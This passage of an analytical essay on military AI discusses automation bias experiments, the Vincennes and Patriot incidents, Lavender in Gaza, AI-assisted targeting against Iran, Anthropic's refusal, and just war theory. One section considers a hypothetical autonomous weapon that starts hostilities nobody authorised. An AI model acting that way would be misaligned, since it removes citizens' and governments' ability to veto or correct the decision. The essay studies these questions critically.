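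In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

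The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet the 516 trials they counted for the cadets are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). Many of the supposed rejections may therefore be cases in which a cadet was already right and kept the answer.

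The figures for wrong advice are more informative. Cadets who could see the aircraft's wings mostly resisted it, while Holbrook's participants, who had nothing to look at, mostly gave in. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that people are much better at resisting a machine's confident but wrong advice when they have evidence of their own.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes the largest test on serving personnel. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

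*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is probably the same work, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky points out that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and warns against relying too much on one study.

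His criticism is fair, but a lower approval rate does not show that people catch a machine's mistakes. An officer who is averse to the machine and rejects a third of its proposals at random is no use as a check. An explanation that makes officers approve more strikes helps only if it persuades them more often when the machine is right than when it is wrong. Participants in an experiment also have no commander pressing them for more targets.

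Advice can influence how people weigh lives as well as how they identify targets. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. Robots and humans were equally persuasive. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

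The study had no control group of cadets who answered repeatedly without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Still, judgements that change this easily are a weak safeguard for proportionality, especially since experts already disagree widely about how many deaths an attack can justify.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a weaker claim. Aegis recorded a civilian transponder code but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. A crew member reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still trained on the airfield the airliner had left, where it may have picked up another aircraft.

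The captain had less than four minutes to decide while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. He relied on what his crew called out to him, and some of it was wrong. The data that could have saved 290 people were on the ship's consoles, so the failure lay more in not looking at the machine's advice than in rejecting it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system wrongly classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile homing in on the Patriot battery's radar. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide, had no working link to their headquarters, and had trained more to recognise generic threats than false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed too. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

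Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The established practice of favouring the automated settings then made the error more dangerous. The battery's crew had full formal authority to hold fire, but they believed a missile was about to hit them and could not reach the people who might have told them otherwise. A ship or battery under real attack may have no time for a better check, which is a reason to do more beforehand to test the software and keep friendly aircraft out of its way.

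### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the Gaza war. The army had checked a sample and knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* adds, from the same investigation, that the army bombed alleged militants at home with unguided bombs.

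The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, states the army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

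Later reporting supports parts of each account. The *NZ Herald* describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that estimates, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, which seems inconsistent with calling it only a database. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. But Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. Citing the *Washington Post*, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

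If Kahn and colleagues are right, there is still a moral problem, but a different one. Automation bias is a fault in the officer at the screen that training may reduce, whereas the officer's superiors decide to set a low threshold or a high limit on civilian deaths, and they can impose it on people with no bias. Such policies may also explain why Israeli personnel distrusted such a system in an experiment while officers in Gaza reported approving its targets almost automatically. Sylvia, in *Israel's Targeting AI*, stresses that human operators approved every target knowingly, so the army cannot blame the software.

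If officers did spend only 20 seconds on each target, the number of targets did not justify it. Working eight hours a day, 100 officers could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people and finished in about 46 days. If 10 percent of the list was wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed as targets, and checking that each target was male would have found very few of them.

### The war with Iran

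American commanders have said publicly that they use AI in the war with Iran. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote on 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In the quoted passage, he does not name the tools or say how long anyone spends reviewing a target.

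The rest of the evidence comes mostly from press reports. Georgia Tech (2026) cites the *Washington Post* for the claim that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It adds that the forces combined Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, with the Maven targeting system to find and rank targets. Such reports often rely on unnamed officials, and they do not establish which strikes the software proposed or how carefully officers checked them.

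Maven's effect on staffing is better documented. An American corps used it to do with about 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Many of the 2,000 probably did routine work, but any of them might have noticed that a building had changed hands.

A strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* says that many people suspected AI, but that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence. This makes the case more relevant to human review, because if a file still lists a school as a military building, a person who checks the proposed target against that file will approve it, whether a machine or a colleague proposed it. In another case, a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by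 an American strike in Iraq in 2024. Marijan calls him the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

Speed also matters when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and that armies have often shown restraint simply because they could not find more targets. Shereshevsky compares a staff that identifies 100 targets in a year with a system that generates 50 in a day. At that rate an army could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. As one remedy, the two lawyers consider presuming that a strike proposed by such a system is unlawful if it would exceed a fixed level of civilian harm. This has the faults of any casualty limit, but it would restrict strikes above that level without authorizing those below it.

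### Anthropic's refusal

On 26 February 2026, two days before the war with Iran began, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement that day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported most military uses of Claude, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and excluded only the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that these weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them.

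The department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while the case continued.

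Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons depends on how reliable they are, so a reliable enough model would remove it. He did not argue that a machine wrongs the people it kills. His refusal also did not cover software that proposes targets to a human, which is how American forces reportedly used Claude against Iran.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, criticises the refusal for this reason. She accepts that it may be ethically valuable, but thinks it implies that having a human authorise the strike is the main safeguard. In her view, officers remain free to judge when a system only displays information, but a system that turns the information into a finished target cuts them off from context they need, for instance to decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. Their approval then gives the attack unearned legitimacy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision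 Support Systems* that official policy has a similar gap, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software.

Villar is right that approval alone proves little, but she goes too far in suggesting that a proposed target always prevents judgement. Human analysts have long given commanders finished target files, and a commander can still ask where a fact came from, how old it is and what evidence contradicts it. Whether an officer can ask a decision-support system the same questions depends on its design and on whether the army allows enough time.

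### What would make the review real

Marijan says that commanders and operators need training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate a machine's recommendations. An army could protect that time by limiting how many targets one person may review in a shift. Unreviewed proposals should lapse, because otherwise a backlog will pressure reviewers to approve them. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to answer for a recommendation he cannot fully audit. The army has probably created that deadline itself if the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

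The reviewer needs at least one piece of evidence that did not come through the system, such as a fresh image or a report from a unit that has watched the target. More detail from the same software is not enough. Each fact in the file should show its date and source.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice. That may help, but their participants had already chosen an answer and still changed it in most cases when the robot's answer differed. It would be safer to stop the strike when the two disagree. If the reviewer first judges that the man is a civilian and the machine's output contradicts this, the case should go to someone else with new evidence, rather than back to the reviewer to reconsider alone.

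Authority to refuse means that a refusal holds unless a named superior overrules it and gives reasons, and that refusing does not damage an officer's career. An analyst who must explain every refusal but no approvals will soon learn that approving is easier.

An army should record refusals as well as approvals. A refusal rate of zero could mean that the machine made no mistakes or that nobody checked its proposals. To tell the difference, the army could add some targets it knows to be false to the queue, with safeguards against attacking them, and count how many the reviewers catch. Investigators could then measure how well the reviewers judge. Airports already test their baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary bags.

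### What a flawed check is worth

Even a hurried reviewer may prevent some deaths. In the district with 100 combatants among 10,000 people, the classifier flagged 495 civilians. A reviewer who recognised only 30 percent of them as civilians would save about 150 people. The duty to take feasible precautions gives an army a strong reason to keep such a check, and it would be unreasonable to abolish it because it misses the other 345.

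But a check can also make the people who rely on it careless. Suppose commanders lower the classifier's threshold because they know a human will review the results, and it now flags 50 percent more civilians, about 743. The same reviewer would leave about 520 of them on the list, more than the stricter threshold would have flagged without a reviewer. The reply therefore holds only if the army sets the threshold as strictly as it would without a reviewer.

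The best-known case of a human check that worked is from September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He had only minutes to decide, but he had his own reasons to doubt the machine. An analyst who sees only a name and a score has no such reasons, so if she approves the strike, nobody has judged whether it is permissible to kill the target.

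## The decision to go to war and the challenge to just war theory

The *jus ad bellum* principles govern the decision to go to war, which can be wrong even if every target is properly checked once the war begins. Most of these principles have little to do with weapons. A country's cause, for example, is equally just whether it fights with rifles or robots. But critics argue that autonomous weapons challenge three of the principles: that war must be a last resort, that its harms must not outweigh the good it does, and that only a legitimate authority may start it.

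### Last resort when few soldiers are at risk

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant expected republics to fight less often than monarchies, because citizens who had to fight and pay for a war would hesitate to agree to it. A government with an autonomous army asks much less of its citizens. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) traces the modern worry that such weapons make it easier to go to war to two 2008 papers. Noel Sharkey wrote that the "body-bag count" was one of the greatest inhibitors of military action. Peter Asaro argued that democratic leaders win over a reluctant public partly by promising few casualties, and feared that robots would make it easier to take an unwilling nation into war.

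Suppose a government expects a war to kill 500 of its own soldiers and 5,000 people on the other side. Autonomous weapons would cut its own deaths to 20 without changing the other side's. Total deaths would fall by only 9 percent, from 5,500 to 5,020, so the moral case for the war would barely improve, but the deaths voters are most likely to hold against the government would fall by 96 percent.

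Blanchard and Taddeo reply that the principle of last resort still holds. A war is unjust if the government has not properly tried other means, however cheap the war is. Whether leaders obey the principle is an empirical question about them, and their failure to obey it is not a defect of the weapon.

Blanchard and Taddeo are right about how to judge a particular war. But a parliament deciding whether to buy an autonomous army faces a different decision, and it may consider how future governments are likely to behave. A father who gives his car keys to a son who often drives drunk has done something wrong, even though the son is the one who breaks the law. Blanchard and Taddeo concede part of this when they accept that technology can influence a leader's judgement about whether peaceful means have run out. Their example is NATO's high-altitude bombing over Kosovo, which followed a decade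 of hopes for quick wars with few casualties. Critics said NATO had not exhausted the alternatives.

### Evidence from earlier wars

Some evidence supports the claim that safer wars are easier to start, though none of it comes from autonomous weapons. John Mueller, an American political scientist, found that public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. At that rate, cutting losses from 500 to 20, as in the example, would keep support about 21 points higher (15 × log₁₀ 25). This estimate is only rough, and later research by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that Americans tolerate losses much better when they expect to win.

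Low risk to its own forces has also helped a government avoid a legislative vote. American law requires the president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the air campaign in Libya passed that limit without approval. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced so little danger.

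However, missiles and remotely piloted drones seem to have made it much easier for governments to choose force before weapons became autonomous. In 1998 President Clinton responded to the bombing of two American embassies by firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan, which put no pilots at risk. Drones later let American presidents attack people in Pakistan and Yemen for years. For a government that already has missiles and drones, autonomy mainly adds the ability to keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio links, and to send out more weapons than it has people to control. Those abilities could still lead a government to believe it can fight a well-armed state with acceptable losses, which drones alone have seldom done.

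### Cheaper defence and rescue

Reducing the risk to a country's own soldiers also helps people whom nobody would otherwise defend. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and the following spring the United States resisted sending troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda. After extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers there, Belgium withdrew its contingent and the Security Council cut the United Nations force to a few hundred. At least half a million people died in the genocide. If governments sometimes fail to fight when they should, reducing the risk to their soldiers could lead them to fight justified wars as well as unjustified ones.

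However, Rwanda is a poor example for autonomous weapons in particular. The killers used machetes at roadblocks and in their neighbours' houses, where it would have been hard for software to tell them from their victims. Protecting the survivors required people on the ground who could stay in the area and question strangers.

Defence against invasion is a better example. A country with fewer soldiers than its attacker can hold a front by using autonomous weapons against tanks and radars, the targets that software recognises most reliably. Some would-be aggressors may not attack if they know this. But an aggressor can buy the same weapons, so they favour peace only where they help the defender more than the attacker, and nobody has shown that they generally do.

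### Proportionality over a whole war

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that when a government weighs the harms of a whole war against its benefits, it may count only the benefits that belong to its just cause, but must count every kind of harm. For example, it may not count an economic revival the war happens to bring as a reason to fight, but it must count economic ruin as a reason not to.

Heather Roff used this account in 2015 to argue that even a country under attack could not satisfy proportionality if it planned to fight with autonomous weapons. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, rejects her argument. Roff begins with an attack met only by machines. The defender has lost property, she says, and property does not justify killing. Phillips answers that the defender is also protecting its territory, which does count toward proportionality. Roff then argues that the weapons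 would embitter the enemy, making peace harder to reach, and would start an arms race, making later wars more likely. Phillips replies that any large advantage in war breeds resentment, and that a country with a just cause need not give up such an advantage to please an aggressor.

His answer on the arms race is weaker. He expects the weapons to belong mostly to stable democracies, whose bureaucracies would prevent rash use. Russia has since used an autonomous drone to attack a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

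Blanchard and Taddeo have a better objection, which is that nobody can calculate whether autonomous weapons make war disproportionate overall, because that would require estimating how each future war affects the length and severity of the next. They also point out that both sides in the debate confuse a weapon's precision with the proportionality of a war, which depends on the war's purpose and everything it destroys.

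Even without the missing estimate, we can calculate how much more frequent wars would have to become to cancel out the lives saved. In the example above, each war kills 9 percent fewer people, so an increase of about 10 percent would be enough. If the weapons also halved deaths on the other side, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent. The argument from frequency is therefore strong against weapons that protect only their owners, but much weaker against weapons that also spare the people they are used against. Blanchard and Taddeo would add that such weapons may change what war is, so that the numbers of wars before and after their introduction are no longer comparable.

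### Escalation

A war can also escalate beyond what its cause justifies because autonomous weapons react to each other faster than governments can. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compares this danger to the stock-market crash of May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes as trading programs responded to one another. An automatic five-second pause in one market helped stop the fall, but Scharre points out that no comparable authority can pause the fighting between two armies.

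The evidence on whether autonomous and uncrewed systems make escalation more likely is thin and mixed. In a wargame that the American research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But in the wargames reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals escalated less in response to the loss of an aircraft if it had no crew. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had cancelled a strike that might have killed 150 people, because it was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

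These findings are compatible. Losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate, as long as people make that decision. If a machine makes it in a second, people have no chance to hold back. The Holy See has raised this worry about nuclear weapons, where the consequences would be worst. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat warns against AI in nuclear weapons systems* (2026) quotes Robert Murphy, the Holy See's representative at the United Nations, as warning that AI would leave less time to deliberate and could hide the basis of critical assessments.

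### Hostilities that nobody authorised

Phillips thinks the real conflict with *jus ad bellum* lies in the principle of authority. In his view, the conflict arises only with weapons that a government deploys in peacetime and leaves to decide whom to fight, when and where, not with weapons that officers release during a war.

In Phillips's example, a system that monitors armed groups abroad detects a real and imminent threat, calculates that diplomacy cannot deal with it, and attacks before any official can respond. It kills only people who are liable to be attacked and captures the rest. Phillips makes the case as favourable as possible to the machine, then asks who went to war. The government did not know about the threat or the attack, so it is hard to call the attack its decision.

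A government could reply that it authorised the system in advance, as it might authorise any other agency to act in its name. Phillips thinks this reply does not suit the weapons' most ambitious defenders, such as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who want machines to enforce the law impartially instead of carrying out a nation's political will. They could argue instead that it no longer matters who starts a war if it has a just cause and meets every other condition. Phillips finds it hard to imagine a competent machine, free of human influence, starting the Iraq War.

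Yitzhak Benbaji argues that authority matters because it gives a veto to the citizens in whose name a war is fought and to the people it is meant to rescue. If either group objects, something is probably wrong with the war. In 1991 the Kuwaitis were better placed than Washington to judge whether liberating Kuwait was worth the harm they would suffer. If a machine starts an attack that is over before anyone can object, neither group can veto it. This is a good argument, and it would hold even if the machine usually chose correctly, because the citizens could not stop it when it chose wrongly.

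The argument is also entirely conceptual and concerns a system that no government is known to have. An accident is more likely. For example, an army at peace could send a radar-hunting munition to patrol its own side of a border, and jamming could throw off the munition's navigation, leading it to destroy a radar in the neighbouring country. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India called the launch a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The incident ended peacefully because Pakistani officials had time to work out that one unarmed missile was probably not the start of a war.

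Governments already delegate some authority to use force in advance. A sentry may return fire without asking the cabinet, and a ship's automatic guns may shoot down a missile, because someone else has attacked first. But a government that wants to keep the authority to open hostilities should not allow weapons operating near another country's forces in peacetime to attack anything that is not already attacking.

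### The pope's case against the theory

Critics of autonomous weapons have so far used just war theory as their standard, but Pope Leo XIV rejected it on 25 May 2026. In *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI, he writes that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war and that it is now "outdated". He considers it dispensable because, in his view, humanity has more effective tools for resolving conflicts, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness (quoted in The Express Tribune, 2026). He still accepts self-defence in the strictest sense, and he insists that lethal decisions remain under human control.

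The timing was political as well as doctrinal. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had recently invoked just war theory, and that Leo had clashed with the White House over the war with Iran and the administration's use of religion to justify conflict.

Earlier popes had moved in the same direction. John XXIII wrote in 1963 that in the atomic age war no longer made sense as a way to repair injustice. Francis wrote in 2020 that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war. However, the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, still lists conditions for legitimate defence by military force, which it calls the traditional elements of just war doctrine. The damage done by the aggressor must be lasting, grave and certain, other means must have proved impractical or ineffective,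 there must be serious prospects of success, and the war must not cause greater evils than it removes.

Catholics disagree about what "outdated" means. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an ally of Pope Leo, told Reuters that the pope was concerned about how world leaders had used the theory to justify going to war. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* interprets the encyclical as a call to re-examine the theory, including legitimate self-defence, given the destructive power of modern weapons and the dubious justifications governments offer.

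### Replies from defenders of the theory

If Leo's objection is that governments abuse the theory, its defenders can easily reply that abuse is no reason to discard it. Murderers often plead self-defence, and courts examine the plea rather than abolish it. A government that claims a just cause invites questions such as whether it tried negotiation and how much harm the war would do. Critics of the Iran war can ask the Trump administration the same questions, which would be harder if nobody accepted the standard.

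That reply gives too little weight to the fact that a court can reject a murderer's plea, whereas a government judges its own case and nearly always rules in its own favour. If the theory mainly reassures soldiers and voters who would otherwise hesitate, it may cause more wars than it prevents. Whether it does is an empirical question that the encyclical's critics cannot settle by citing the theory's purpose, nor Leo by listing wars that leaders have called just.

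Defenders can also argue that the right of self-defence, which Leo keeps, still has to be applied using the Catechism's conditions. A country under attack must decide whether the attack is serious enough for war, whether anything else would stop it, and how much harm it may do in response. Albert's argument that democracies should follow a path of less harm in military AI likewise requires some way of deciding which harms are worth causing. Strict self-defence allows fewer reasons for war than the older theory, since Aquinas allowed wars to punish wrongdoing and many modern theorists allow wars to rescue another country's people. Read literally, Leo's words would have ruled out a foreign army going to war to stop the killing in Rwanda, though they would let it help a state that had been invaded if defending an ally counts as self-defence.

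Leo therefore mainly challenges *jus ad bellum*. Someone who may fight only in self-defence must still spare civilians and prisoners, and the Holy See continues to rely on those rules.

### How the Vatican argues about the weapons

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, condemns autonomous weapons partly on just war grounds. It warns that by making war more viable, these weapons work against the principle of war as a last resort in legitimate self-defence, and it objects that they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Daniel Pacho combined the two points when he spoke for the Holy See in Geneva in February 2026. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026), he said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear, "dangerously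 lowering the threshold for conflict".

The encyclical puts more weight on the nature of war itself. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), a summary by the American bishops, quotes Leo, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable", and calls moral judgement in war an exclusively human domain. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Leo urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before the conference in Geneva.

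The Holy See's paper for that conference, dated 19 November 2026, gives the fullest argument. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* quotes its central claim, that machines can only calculate and "moral judgement cannot be reduced to a calculation", because judgement involves conscience, responsibility and recognising others as people. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish version of a Vatican News report, the Holy See considers obeying humanitarian law necessary but not sufficient. Obeying the law does not settle the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force to a machine. The Holy See cites the Martens clause in support.

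The claim about calculation does not by itself show that a person must judge each strike, since a commander can use his conscience before launch even if the munition only calculates. The Holy See's practical demands do more to support that requirement. It wants controls that still work when communications fail, and it wants people to have a real opportunity to refuse a recommendation. It also denies that nominal supervision is control when the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene. That standard would be hard for a warship's automatic guns to meet, unless the decision to switch them on counts as enough control.

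It also asks for a binding agreement, a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime, and a ban on those that target people or can be expected to cause incidental casualties. This ban is much stricter than the proportionality requirement and would rule out even the morning attack on the radar beside the family's house.

### Human control without just war theory

People can demand human control without accepting just war theory. A pacifist can oppose autonomous weapons because they make killing easier, though she also opposes other weapons. A government that cares only about its own survival has good reason to keep people in charge of weapons that might start a war by accident. A lawyer can cite the treaty duty to call off an unlawful attack. Owuamanam treats the machine's choice of a human target as a moral line, and warns that terms like "thresholds" and "acceptable risk"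 can hide what people are deciding.

None of these positions depends on a view about just causes or last resort. But most leave unclear what the person in control should do. An officer with a working radio link and plenty of time still needs to know whom he may attack, how much harm to bystanders he may accept and when he must stop. Pacifists answer that he may not attack at all. Anyone who accepts self-defence, as Leo does, needs a fuller answer, and so far the Holy See has taken most of its answer from the *jus in bello* rules.
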